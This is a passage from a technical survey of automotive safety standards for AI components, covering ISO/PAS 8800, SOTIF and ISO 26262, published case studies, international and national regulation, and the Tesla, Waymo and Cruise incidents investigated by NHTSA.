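Clauses 8.5.2 and 8.6 cover the categories of evidence and the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. Each is about a page long, and only their titles are public. Burton's article discusses both subjects at length, so it is the best available guide to the reasoning behind the clauses, though ISO may divide the evidence differently.

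He starts from an ideal. Let *A*(*i*) mean that an input *i* satisfies the assumptions, for example that the pedestrian is within 50 m, and let *G* be the guarantee that the system locates the person accurately enough. The system is safe if, for every input, *A*(*i*) implies *G*. Nobody can prove this for all possible pictures. Burton therefore replaces it with a condition on the measured failure rate λ:

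1 − λ ≥ *AC*

*AC* is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable probability that the guarantee holds. His first category of evidence is direct measurement of λ, which is not enough alone because test results differ from failure rates on the road. The second category examines the model's weaknesses, such as whether its errors come singly or in long runs. The third measures how many errors the car catches in operation, and the fourth consists of steps taken during design, such as setting better criteria for the training data.

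An invented example shows how the first three fit together. A detector misses 1% of pedestrians, and the developers have sorted the misses by cause:

| Cause of the miss | Missed by the model | Caught in operation | Still missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person partly hidden | 0.6% | 90% | 0.06% |
| Glare | 0.3% | 50% | 0.15% |
| Unusual appearance | 0.1% | 0% | 0.10% |
| Total | 1.0% | | 0.31% |

If *AC* is 99.5%, the system passes, since it may miss up to 0.5%. The rarest cause accounts for a tenth of the model's misses but a third of those that remain. The developers should probably work on that cause next, and they have to do so in design because nothing catches these misses in operation.

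The conclusion depends on judgement as well as these figures. Someone has to argue that the three causes are the only important ones and that 99.5% is the right criterion. Burton calls the step from the evidence to the real failure rate a "leap of faith" and wants the evidence to make it as small as possible. He expects machine-learning safety to require statistical arguments, unlike the safety of conventional software, but also expects engineers to repeat the work until they reach a qualitative consensus.

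In his article, Burton also criticised safety engineers for describing processes and argument structures without detailed criteria for the evidence. The same criticism applies to ISO/PAS 8800, which he went on to finish. Its design requirements call for "sufficient measures", and developers have to argue what is sufficient. Burton did not think, however, that one set of methods and metrics could suit every use of machine learning, and he expected proven sets to emerge over time for particular applications.

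### What became of the 2017 recommendations

Salay and colleagues addressed their advice to ISO 26262, but ISO/PAS 8800 is where most of it could take effect:

| Recommendation of 2017 | Outcome in ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|
| Widen the definition of hazard to include harm from the way people and vehicles interact | Left to the vehicle-level standards; SOTIF covers foreseeable misuse |
| Require fault-finding tools made for machine learning | Changed: developers must analyse the AI system and its datasets for safety, largely with general methods |
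| Accept partial specifications, with requirements for training data and protection around the model | Largely adopted, in clauses 9 to 11 |
| Do not allow end-to-end networks | Not adopted: the document is open to all AI methods |
| State what a technique is for, instead of prescribing it | Largely adopted, through objectives and project-specific arguments |

In their third recommendation, Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard could require conventional programming for any function that people can fully specify. ISO/PAS 8800 omits this and instead requires developers to justify that their chosen AI can meet the requirements. This is a weaker condition because a trained model may be able to do a task that a simple program would do more predictably.

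For the fifth, ISO did some of the detailed work that Salay and Czarnecki had attempted in 2018. Annex C, about seven pages long, compares ISO 26262 with the needs of machine learning. In the August 2024 draft, the annex adapts Part 6 of ISO 26262. Like all the annexes, it is informative.

The clearest difference is over the fourth recommendation, in which Salay and colleagues rejected end-to-end networks, whose internal parts can change with retraining. Annex F is titled "Identification of software units within NN-based systems", which suggests that its drafters saw some prospect of finding usable parts inside a network. A developer who cannot find such parts has no separate sign detector to test, so most of the evidence must come from tests of the whole driving function, which require enormous driving distances.

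## 2025 and 2026: first applications of ISO/PAS 8800 and criticism of it

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to argue for each project that their safety measures are sufficient, so its usefulness depends on those arguments. The first published examples come from researchers and a chip maker. None includes a finished assurance argument that an independent assessor has examined.

### A battery charge estimator

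An electric car has to estimate how much charge is left in its battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may keep charging a full battery, which can then overheat or release gas into the passenger compartment. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, researchers at the Swedish institute RISE explored how an independent assessor could evaluate an estimator built on a neural network. They used only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800, because the estimator lacks the complex sensors that SOTIF covers.

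The researchers first had to decide which document governs each part of their design, which puts a simple programmed monitor beside the network. The monitor checks voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate before the battery overheats. They applied ISO 26262 to the monitor and ISO/PAS 8800 to the network. They then assigned each safety measure on the ISO 26262 list for sensors to one of the two. The network's measures included detecting estimates that freeze or oscillate and handling inputs outside the valid range. ISO/PAS 8800 added the questions of whether the training data represent real use and whether they stay valid over time.

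A monitor can take over all the safety requirements only if it can intervene for every way the network might fail; otherwise, the network must still meet some of them. Yang and Wang also present their pedestrian monitor as a way to comply with both documents, since it records how each warning follows from a safety goal, but they report no outside assessment.

The RISE researchers corrupted the inputs of a network that another group had published. The network reads voltage, current and temperature as 64-bit numbers. The researchers fixed a single bit at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge and compared the network's estimates with those it made from the uncorrupted inputs. They repeated this for 62 bits of each input, testing 372 combinations in all. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors and faults in the temperature the smallest, although some temperature faults distorted the data most.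 The effect also depended on the charge. Fixing bit 11 of the voltage at 1 made no difference until the charge fell below about 44%, because the bit was already 1. Below that level, the same fault can turn a scaled voltage of 0.4 into 1.6, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1.

The experiment shows that something has to catch corrupted inputs before the network uses them, but it is weak evidence of whether the battery is safe. The researchers published the size of the errors but not their direction, and only underestimates lead to the worst hazard. The data cover discharging, while the danger arises during charging. The researchers have not yet tested the monitor, and they ran no experiment on the two questions about training data, which are the new part. They were independent of the network's developers, but they had no assurance argument to assess.

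### Hands-off driving on the wrong road

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by four engineers at Qualcomm, concerns low-level perception (LLP), the first processing of raw sensor data. In their example, LLP checks whether the car is on a road where the driver may let go of the wheel. The feature is Level 2, so the driver must still supervise. The hazard is that the software wrongly locates the car on a motorway when it is on an ordinary road beside one. The car then offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

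The engineers rated this event S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM under ISO 26262. They report that people often take a QM rating to mean that a component needs no further safety analysis. SOTIF, however, requires a closer look at the residual risk whenever somebody could be hurt and the event is not controllable in general, as the ratings indicated here. The engineers assumed the risk was above the acceptable level and applied ISO/PAS 8800.

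They started from one SOTIF requirement, that the car use diverse sensors to make sure it stays within its ODD, and derived nine requirements from it. These are some of them:

| Where the requirement comes from | What LLP must do |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Lose less than 1% accuracy when the GPS position is 5 m off |
| Reliability | Be right at least 99% of the time, with at most one error in ten hours |
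| Fairness | Keep accuracy within 2% across urban, suburban and rural areas |
| Safety analysis | Request a safe state within 100 milliseconds if confidence drops below 0.80 |
| Known weaknesses | Check the camera and GPS every ten minutes |

The thresholds are illustrative, and the engineers ran no tests. Some of the numbers also conflict. LLP makes at least five judgements a second, or 180,000 in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors in that time, while the same requirement allows one. The ten-minute check allows a GPS error of up to 10 m, which could place the car on the neighbouring road.

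The engineers do explain that developers in a real project would correct such numbers by estimating the remaining risk from tests, comparing it with a target such as one undesired event per million kilometres, and tightening the requirements until the system met the target. The paper is most convincing on the narrower point that a QM rating does not show an AI component is harmless.

### A lane detector with a target for the whole car

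*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) attempts what neither example does, which is to start from a tolerable accident rate and work down to a score for the network. The network is part of a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane on an American highway at 31 m/s (112 km/h). The study builds on AMLAS and does not cite ISO/PAS 8800, but it covers the step that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves to others. Simon Burton, who led the ISO project, is a co-author.

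| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole car | Leave the safe part of the road with a probability below 1 in 100 million per hour |
| Perception | Misjudge the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 m for over 143 frames in a row with a probability of 4.7 in a billion per hour |
| Trained model | Accuracy of at least 88.9%, recall above 91.0%, precision above 99.5% |

Recall is the share of real lane markings that the model finds, and precision is the share of reported markings that are real. Because each number has a written justification, an assessor can trace the model's scores back to the requirements for the car.

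The step from the perception requirement to the model's scores is the weakest. To allow for errors that persist from frame to frame, the team assumed that the probability of an error grows by 5% with each frame. They calculated that at least 97.3% of frames must be correct, but then settled on 88.9%, citing other safeguards in the car and validation results that the paper does not include.

The 2.7% is also doubtful. It matches the result of multiplying 143 probabilities, each 5% higher than the one before, but these exceed 100% after about 75 frames. The calculation also limits the probability of failure in a single run of 143 frames to 6 in 10 billion. The team's figures imply 100 frames a second, or about 2,500 such runs an hour, so the hourly probability of failure could be about 300 times what the perception requirement allows.

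Shahbeigi and colleagues left the full derivation to a later paper and tested no model. Their study gives an example of a traceable chain of requirements. It also shows how easily the chain can break when engineers convert failures per hour into errors per frame, even when those engineers helped write the guidance.

### What companies do with it

Published examples of applying ISO/PAS 8800 may not reflect everyday work. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed 18 industry professionals and researchers, 11 of them in Sweden, for *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026), a master's thesis written with IBM. Some interviewees knew the standard, but their organisations had no formal process for following it. No law requires them to follow it, and a company that complies early may have to redo the work when ISO revises the text.

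Several interviewees also said the standards conflict with how companies now write software. Teams release small changes continuously, while the standards assume a hierarchy in which requirements come first and documents are ready on time. One interviewee thought it made no sense to compile a safety case for each of thousands of updates, and claimed that companies call themselves compliant with ISO 26262 without doing everything it requires. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld suggest adding compliance checks to each short development cycle and want future revisions of ISO/PAS 8800 to give guidance for continuous releases.

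The first-round interviewees had worked in the industry for 21 years on average. Across both rounds, however, people most often had only general knowledge of subjects such as ISO/PAS 8800 and no practical experience with them. The thesis is therefore better evidence that companies have not adopted ISO/PAS 8800 than of how hard it would be to follow.

### From the car's risk to a component's score

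The main criticism of ISO/PAS 8800 is that its life cycle starts too late. It begins when the AI system receives safety requirements, and critics argue that nobody yet has a dependable way to derive those requirements from the risk of the whole car.

Werling and colleagues, who describe BMW's framework, treat the problem as a quantitative one that becomes acute at Level 3. In a Level 2 lane-keeping system, engineers can program a limit on the steering force and develop it to ASIL D. The limit prevents violent swerves, and the driver can correct gentle ones. At Level 3 the driver is not watching the road, so the perception system has to meet a much stricter limit, which has to be derived from the acceptable risk of the car. BMW addresses this with the combination of redundant sensors and simulation described earlier.

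*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) is a position paper by Nolte, Salem and other engineers from the Technical University of Braunschweig, Mercedes-Benz, the truck maker MAN and other organizations. They object that ISO/PAS 8800 requires traceability from the car's safety to the AI component but provides no method for achieving it. Researchers have not even agreed on how to measure the safety of the whole car. They argue that engineers should first specify how the car must behave, in terms that do not depend on the technology inside it.

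They illustrate this with an invented case. An automated car drives down a city street towards a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. A hazard analysis of the car's behaviour shows that it could follow its lane too fast to stop in time. In the SOTIF analysis, the cause is an insufficiency of specification, because nobody had specified that parked vehicles create hidden areas where people may be standing. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area.

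No score for a pedestrian detector would reveal this problem. Even if the detector found every visible person in the test set, the car would still be going too fast, because this person is not visible until it is too late.

The proposed fix is to define behavioural competencies, which state what the car must be able to do, the outcome it must achieve and how well it must perform. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, already lists "responding to vulnerable road users" as a competency, and Nolte and colleagues extend it to road users who are hidden. From this they derive a requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas. Engineers can then trace a label, such as one marking the gap between parked vans, back to the collision it should help to prevent.

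The case has no numbers, but adding some shows that the method can derive a useful requirement for the perception system from what the car must do. Suppose a person steps out 10 m ahead, and the car reacts within half a second and brakes at 7 m/s². At 30 km/h it stops after about 9 m, but at 50 km/h it hits the person at about 44 km/h. The competency could therefore require the car to pass such gaps at no more than 30 km/h. To slow gently to that speed from 50 km/h, at 3 m/s², the car has to recognise a gap from about 38 m away.

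It still does not specify how often the system may overlook a gap. To set that limit, engineers need to know how often people step out of gaps and how many collisions are acceptable, which BMW's framework tries to estimate. Engineers can therefore combine the two approaches, using competencies to decide what to measure and statistics to decide how good the result must be. Nolte and colleagues call their method a starting point that needs further research and validation.

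### How much of the difficulty comes from AI

Nolte and colleagues also use the hidden pedestrian to argue that much of what engineers call an AI problem comes from the open road, where nobody can foresee every situation. The car would make the same mistake if people had written all of its software, because the specification omits hidden areas. The researchers class the labels and composition of datasets, the opacity of networks and their sensitivity to small input changes as specific to AI.

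ISO/PAS 8800 defines an AI model as something that makes inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". The definition includes neural networks and some older expert systems, but excludes programs that only apply fixed rules.

Earlier criticism of ISO 26262 partly supports Werling and colleagues. One of the examples Spanfelner and colleagues gave when they objected to the standard in 2012 was a radar that mistook drinks cans for cars. Werling and colleagues also found that most of their statistical methods work whether or not a component uses machine learning, although trained components need extra care. If this is right, a company can do one hazard analysis of the car's behaviour and use it for all three standards.

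However, opacity matters after something goes wrong. Investigators of the Tempe crash could point to the assumptions in Uber's software that kept it from predicting Herzberg's path, and Uber could change them. If a trained network had learned the same assumptions, engineers would have had no line of code to find and could only have retrained the network and tested whether the behaviour had gone.

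Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, looked at the part that does belong to AI. They list five limitations of networks that process camera images:

- poor generalisation, as when a network fails in unfamiliar scenes
- inefficiency, which can delay its output
- a lack of explainability
- implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air
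- a lack of robustness to small changes in the input

They compared nine standards, technical reports and laws and judged that ISO/PAS 8800 gives the most comprehensive guidance on machine learning. They concluded that the documents still do not fully cover the five limitations, because the limitations differ so much from one another.

They then assessed each limitation twice, using a HARA for accidents and the equivalent analysis in ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, for attacks. Lack of robustness was serious in both. The sensitivity that makes a network misread a slightly unusual image also lets an attacker make it report an empty road by putting a sticker on a vehicle. Implausible outputs were a greater concern for security than for safety, because an attacker might provoke them deliberately. SOTIF excludes attacks, so a company that keeps the two analyses separate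 may unknowingly study the same weakness twice, or each team may leave it to the other.

Pavlitska and colleagues based their ratings on their own judgement, without accident data or a wider panel of experts. The ratings are a reasonable guide to where to look first, but they do not show how much risk each limitation adds on the road. Estimating that risk would again require the missing link between a network's errors and the car's behaviour.

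### Driving models without separate parts

All these methods assume that the car contains an AI component with its own task, such as finding lane markings. An end-to-end model, which Salay and colleagues advised against in 2017, is a single trained network without such components. A vision-language-action model goes further by combining camera images, text and driving actions in one large network. Neither model has a separate lane detector to which developers could assign a recall of 91%.

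Developers use such models anyway. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI*, describe how Tesla improves its end-to-end system, which works from camera images. A new version first runs in customers' cars without controlling them. More than 200 automatic triggers flag possible mistakes, and Tesla collects the recordings, retrains the network and repeats the cycle. This finds rare situations efficiently, but Ullrich and colleagues found no information from Tesla on the safety argument for then letting a version drive the car.

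One proposal divides the safety argument by the work people do, because it can no longer be divided by the parts of the car. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, developed a template for this at the University of Warwick with Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end driving software. They consider such a system difficult to justify by standards alone, because it lacks validated standards. Their template splits the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe into three phases: requirements, testing, and operation after release. It then splits the phases into 15 stages, such as test planning or incident handling, and examines each stage under six headings, which makes 90 branches. The headings, borrowed from factory quality control, are people, tools, materials (which here include datasets and test results), methods, measurement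 and environment.

The template also has a place for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false. For example, a defeater for the claim that the training data are correctly labelled might be that annotators overlook people in dark coats. The developers must either refute each defeater or openly accept it as a residual risk.

A template like this makes it hard to forget a whole area of work, and Chen and colleagues designed it so that software can draw and update the argument when the system changes. Its weakness is that good evidence in all 90 branches may show only that the work was careful. Evidence of how often the car will hit someone has to come from the behaviour of the whole car.

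End-to-end models have one advantage here. If a single network does all the driving, the limit on the car's risk applies directly to that network, and nobody has to derive an error rate for a lane detector. But showing that the network meets the limit again requires long test distances.

Behavioural competencies may suit these models better than component scores. Testers can check whether a car driven by an end-to-end network slows down beside parked vans without knowing how the network works. But they would not know why it slowed, and a network that responds only to narrow streets might not slow down beside vans on a wide one. A vision-language-action model might generate an explanation, but an assessor would need evidence that the explanation is accurate.

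The monitor from the battery example also still works without the internal parts, since it needs only the network's inputs and outputs. A programmed check could still reject a path that leads into a solid object. It is less useful for the hidden pedestrian, because the path is clear when the check runs.

### Three revisions at different stages

ISO is revising all three documents, and the revision of ISO 26262, the oldest, is the furthest along. ISO registered Part 9 of the third edition, on safety analyses, as a new project on 21 October 2024. The ballot on the draft of Part 8 runs until early January 2027.

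ISO's catalogue has listed the SOTIF standard, ISO 21448 (2022), for revision since 14 October 2025. ISO says a second edition will replace the 2022 text and recorded it as a working draft on 3 July 2026, so the national votes are still to come. Its scope opens with the same words as the current one and does not indicate that the new edition will explain how to break down a car's risk into targets for its components.

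Of the three standards, ISO/PAS 8800 is the least advanced in its revision. ISO has marked the 2024 document "to be revised" since 10 February 2026. In May 2026 ISO listed two preliminary projects for a successor, 8800-1 and 8800-2, both marked as abandoned. The numbering suggests that ISO had considered splitting the document in two. The current text can remain valid until December 2030 at the latest. If the new edition of ISO 26262 appears well before then, developers will have to work out for themselves how AI guidance written around the 2018 edition applies to the new one.

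## How law uses the standards, and what road incidents show

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires carmakers to follow ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or ISO/PAS 8800. The standards still carry legal weight because approval authorities, recalls, contracts and courts give companies reasons to follow them.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

Europe and Japan use type approval, which means an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. In December 2021, for example, Germany's motor transport authority approved Drive Pilot, a Level 3 motorway system from Mercedes-Benz. It applied United Nations (2020) Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, in force since January 2021. Assessors trained in ISO 26262 will expect to see the analyses that standard describes, even if the law does not require them by name.

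American manufacturers certify their own cars. The road-safety agency NHTSA then investigates possible defects and seeks recalls. In November 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise recalled 950 cars because of how their software behaved after a collision.

A carmaker that buys a camera can use the contract to require the supplier to develop its software to ASIL B and hand over the safety analyses. Since 2022, EU law has required makers of driverless vehicles to ensure, through contracts or other arrangements, that their suppliers meet most of the makers' own safety-management duties. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* extended this requirement to every organisation that helps develop, build or operate the driving system.

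Courts ask what the state of the art was. In 2009, in a case about an airbag set off by a pothole, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a manufacturer must take the safety measures that the latest science and technology make possible when the product goes on sale, and that common industry practice can fall short of this. Nolte and colleagues explain that, depending on the law, the state of the art can combine research, standards and industry practice. Following a standard is therefore useful evidence for a company but does not guarantee a successful defence. A claimant could also cite ISO/PAS 8800 against a developer who never analysed its training data for safety.

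### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted common rules for automated driving systems. According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, they cover Levels 3 to 5. There are two instruments because countries belong to two different treaties:

- Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's approvals. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July, and they will have adopted it six months later unless more than a fifth of them object.
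- Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to the other treaty, whose members include the United States and China. Each country has to bring it into national law through its own procedures.

Both require the system to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", a benchmark that Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* calls central. Manufacturers must have a safety management system, meaning the processes, training and responsibilities a company uses to manage safety. According to UN News (2026), auditors must check this system, and it must cover the driving system's whole life. Manufacturers must also submit a safety case and monitor their vehicles on the road.

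The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on these three elements than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). ISO/PAS 8800 similarly replaced tables of methods with arguments for each project.

The rules require work similar to that in the ISO standards, but conformity with an ISO standard is not among the six groups of draft requirements listed in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The connection is closer in the vocabulary, where many core definitions match international standards, including ISO 26262, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States.

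The rules on AI itself are less detailed. Bennett Jones reports that they bar a system from relying on learning that modifies it in real time. ISO/PAS 8800 also largely leaves this problem aside. Nolte and colleagues point out that it states that retraining during operation may be subject to other requirements.

Regulators are already discussing additions. GlobalAutoRegs summarises October 2026 papers that include a Japanese plan to examine whether end-to-end systems need their own rules, since investigators may be unable to reproduce or explain the systems' decisions. The Netherlands proposed an AI management system covering data, model development and changes, so that authorities would not have to repeat the approval for every model update. The summary of that proposal names ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/IEC 42001, a general standard for managing AI, but not ISO/PAS 8800.

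### What EU law takes from the standards

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* has governed the approval of driverless vehicles since 2022. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between hubs, and automated valet parking. Manufacturers could register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type per year, and the 2026 amendment lifts that limit only for valet parking.

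The regulation divides hazards much as the ISO standards do. Its definition of functional safety concerns malfunctions, as in ISO 26262. Its definition of operational safety is close to SOTIF and covers hazards that arise without a fault, from functional insufficiencies such as missed detections, disturbances such as fog or low sun, and foreseeable misuse. The regulation has no third category for AI components. Manufacturers must document how their system processes data if it keeps learning, but the regulation has nothing comparable to the dataset life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800.

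One rule requires whoever assesses the safety concept to be competent as an assessor for ISO 26262 (2018) and ISO/PAS 21448, the first version of SOTIF. The manufacturer does not have to conform to either document. ISO has withdrawn ISO/PAS 21448, but the 2026 amendment left the reference to it unchanged.

The regulation defines unreasonable risk more precisely than the standards do. A risk is unreasonable if it is higher than with a human driver in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle's risk is not unreasonable, both in total and in each safety-relevant scenario. It therefore cannot offset extra danger to cyclists with greater safety for passengers, as a developer who applied GAMAB only to the total risk could.

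A footnote gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the death rate is no higher than this would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 vehicles driving day and night.

Authorities must also run or witness physical tests. Some of the required behaviour will be familiar from the SOTIF examples:

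| Situation | Required behaviour |
|---|---|
| A visible pedestrian crosses at up to 5 km/h | Avoid a collision at speeds up to 60 km/h |
| A hidden pedestrian crosses | Reduce the speed at impact by at least 20 km/h |
| A manhole cover or small branch lies in the lane | Do not brake harder than 5 m/s² because of it |

A car that drives too fast past parked vans can fail the second requirement. The car in the earlier example, which slowed only from 50 to 44 km/h before it hit the hidden person, would fail no matter how good its pedestrian detector was.

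Approval means the authority accepts the remaining risk when the vehicle enters service, but the manufacturer remains responsible for safety. The certificate for the safety management system lasts at most three years. If the authority finds major failings that the manufacturer does not address immediately, it must withdraw the certificate.

### How the AI Act treats vehicles

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for high-risk AI, including AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by certain EU laws. Most of these duties do not apply directly to a car's pedestrian detector, because the Act lists vehicle type-approval law in Section B of its Annex I, and Article 2(2) limits which of the Act's provisions apply to products covered by the laws in that section.

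Articles 107 and 109 of the AI Act amend the EU's vehicle laws. They require the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain detailed rules on AI safety components in vehicles. These requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Commission wrote its driverless-vehicle regulation under the same power that Article 109 covers, so future versions of that regulation are a likely place for the requirements to appear. The recitals of the March 2026 amendment do not mention the AI Act, whose general date of application was then five months away.

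The phrase "take into account" leaves the Commission considerable freedom. The data requirements would fit easily into vehicle law, and clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 already gives developers a way to organise the work. Human oversight is harder to apply to a car without a driver. The 2022 regulation allows for a remote operator who can request a safe stop but may not drive, and that role might provide the oversight.

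In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The date matters less for cars than for products such as medical devices, because most of these duties do not bind carmakers directly.

The Act and ISO/PAS 8800 define AI differently. Nolte and colleagues argue that the Act's definition is broad enough to include any sufficiently complex rule-based program. ISO/PAS 8800 excludes such programs. If vehicle law adopted the Act's definition, a carmaker might have to produce AI documentation for a rule-based emergency brake that ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover.

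### China and the United States

China helped draft the global regulation and is adding requirements of its own. GlobalAutoRegs lists GB 44721:2026, a mandatory national standard for automated driving systems in passenger and goods vehicles. At a UN session in January 2026, China's delegate said the national rules built on the global draft with more detailed provisions. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that these provisions include technical requirements for Levels 3 and 4 and stronger duties to train and inform users.

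China has also issued its own versions of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as the recommended standards GB/T 34590 and GB/T 43267. Xinhua mentions neither, so it is unclear from its account whether the mandatory standard cites them.

In the United States, federal vehicle standards do not require a safety case or conformity with any of the three ISO documents. NHTSA helped draft the global regulation but has not made it American law. In July 2026 it began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management systems. Comments are open until July 2027.

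The regulatory trend is otherwise towards fewer rules. The law firm Covington's review, *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), notes that in January NHTSA asked which "vestigial" standards no longer serve a meaningful safety purpose. However, NHTSA has kept one important source of information, the required reports of incidents involving automated systems and Level 2 driver assistance. It explains in its notice that it is seeking to renew this duty for three years, with lighter requirements.

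The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adopting the global regulation but objected to copying it into federal standards. By law, those standards must be objective and measurable so that a manufacturer can determine for itself whether a car complies. The Alliance argues that rules about a company's processes set no minimum level of safety, and that outside reviewers also must rely on judgement. It says nobody can yet measure the "competent and careful human driver" benchmark.

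The criticism is fair, but the Alliance's alternative has the same weakness. It recommends rewriting absolute duties, such as the rule that a system "shall not cause collisions", in terms of unreasonable risk, and cites ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as examples. Neither standard sets a numerical limit for that risk. A fixed set of tests would be easier to enforce, but developers could tune their cars to pass, and the tests would miss situations nobody had listed.

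| Rules | Position in December 2026 | Role of the ISO standards |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not in force before the end of January 2027 | Similar work required |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted; countries must bring it into national law | Similar work required |
| EU driverless-vehicle regulation | In force, amended in March | Assessors must know ISO 26262 and the 2019 version of SOTIF |
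| China's GB 44721:2026 | Mandatory national standard | National versions of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 exist, as recommended standards |
| US federal standards | Self-certification, with recalls | None required |

### Three failures on the road

NHTSA's investigations and recalls show how automated systems fail in ordinary use. Three cases since 2023 have quite different causes, and the agency attributed none of the three to a broken part.

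In October 2024 NHTSA opened investigation PE24-031 into about 2.4 million Teslas with the company's "Full Self-Driving" software, a Level 2 system. It had reports of four crashes in which a car entered an area of poor visibility with the system switched on. One car hit and killed a pedestrian. The triggering conditions were sun glare, fog and airborne dust. The suspected insufficiency was that the system did not detect when visibility was too poor for it to work properly, or did not respond properly. NHTSA had not found the cars defective when it opened the investigation.

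ISO's 2019 text gives a rising sun that affects a camera as an example, so this condition should have been easy to find. The important step is then deciding how the car should respond. Engineers could restrict the function, add another type of sensor, or develop a runtime monitor that warns the driver early enough. They would also have to consider a driver who has stopped paying attention, as the operator had in Tempe.

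In October 2025 NHTSA opened investigation PE25-013 into how Waymo's driverless taxis behave around school buses. One of the taxis in Atlanta had stopped for a school bus and then driven around it while children were getting off, although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles that December to correct the software. By then the school district in Austin had reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, some after Waymo had already updated the cars.

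The triggering condition was a stopped school bus, perhaps only from certain angles. Waymo said the Atlanta car approached from where it could not see the lights or the stop arm. If so, the insufficiency was partly in perception. But a car that has recognised a school bus could also wait until it can tell that no children are crossing, and if nobody required this, the specification was insufficient too. SOTIF's analysis of roads, traffic and driver behaviour should have identified the scenario, since American drivers learn the school-bus rule before they get a licence. The repeat incidents in Austin point to a second SOTIF activity, verifying a correction against the known hazardous scenario and its variations before treating the problem as solved.

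Cruise's recall followed a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but also hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m. According to the recall report, the collision detection software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car was programmed to respond to side impacts by pulling out of traffic.

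The triggering condition was a person on the ground under the car after a frontal impact. The wrong classification was a performance insufficiency. Letting the car move off without checking that nobody was underneath was arguably an insufficiency of specification. Pulling over was meant as a safety measure, and under ISO's 2019 text engineers are expected to estimate how each measure affects the intended function. Engineers who analyse the hazards of the manoeuvre itself, using a guideword such as "not requested", are led fairly directly to ask what happens if the car moves when it should stay still.

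Test driving would probably not have found this problem. Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A million miles of test driving would have had at most a 10% chance of including one. The draft global regulation addressed the situation by requiring a car to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs otherwise. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that in many parts of the United States no such agent would arrive quickly.

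The case also shows a weakness of relying on recalls. A regulator that acts only after an incident depends heavily on what the manufacturer tells it, and Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian. In 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

SOTIF's categories fit all three cases and point to different remedies. The fit is less impressive than it looks, because almost any failure can be called an "insufficiency of specification" afterwards by saying that the specification should have ruled it out. A harder test would be to give engineers the pre-incident design and see whether the prescribed analysis led them to the scenario.

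### Whether conformity makes cars safer

These cases cannot show whether following the standards reduces crashes. Companies rarely publish evidence of conformity, so outsiders do not know which of the standards' activities Tesla, Waymo or Cruise carried out, or how well. The three failures also do not show how many others the same analyses prevented.

There appears to be no published study comparing crash rates between vehicles developed to these standards and similar vehicles that were not. Researchers have compared crash rates for vehicles with and without individual functions. Cicchino, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found in 2017 that cars with forward-collision warning and automatic braking hit the car ahead about half as often as the same models without them. She could make this comparison because the equipment was optional. Her result shows that emergency braking works,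 but it cannot separate the effect of the function from the effect of how carefully engineers developed it.

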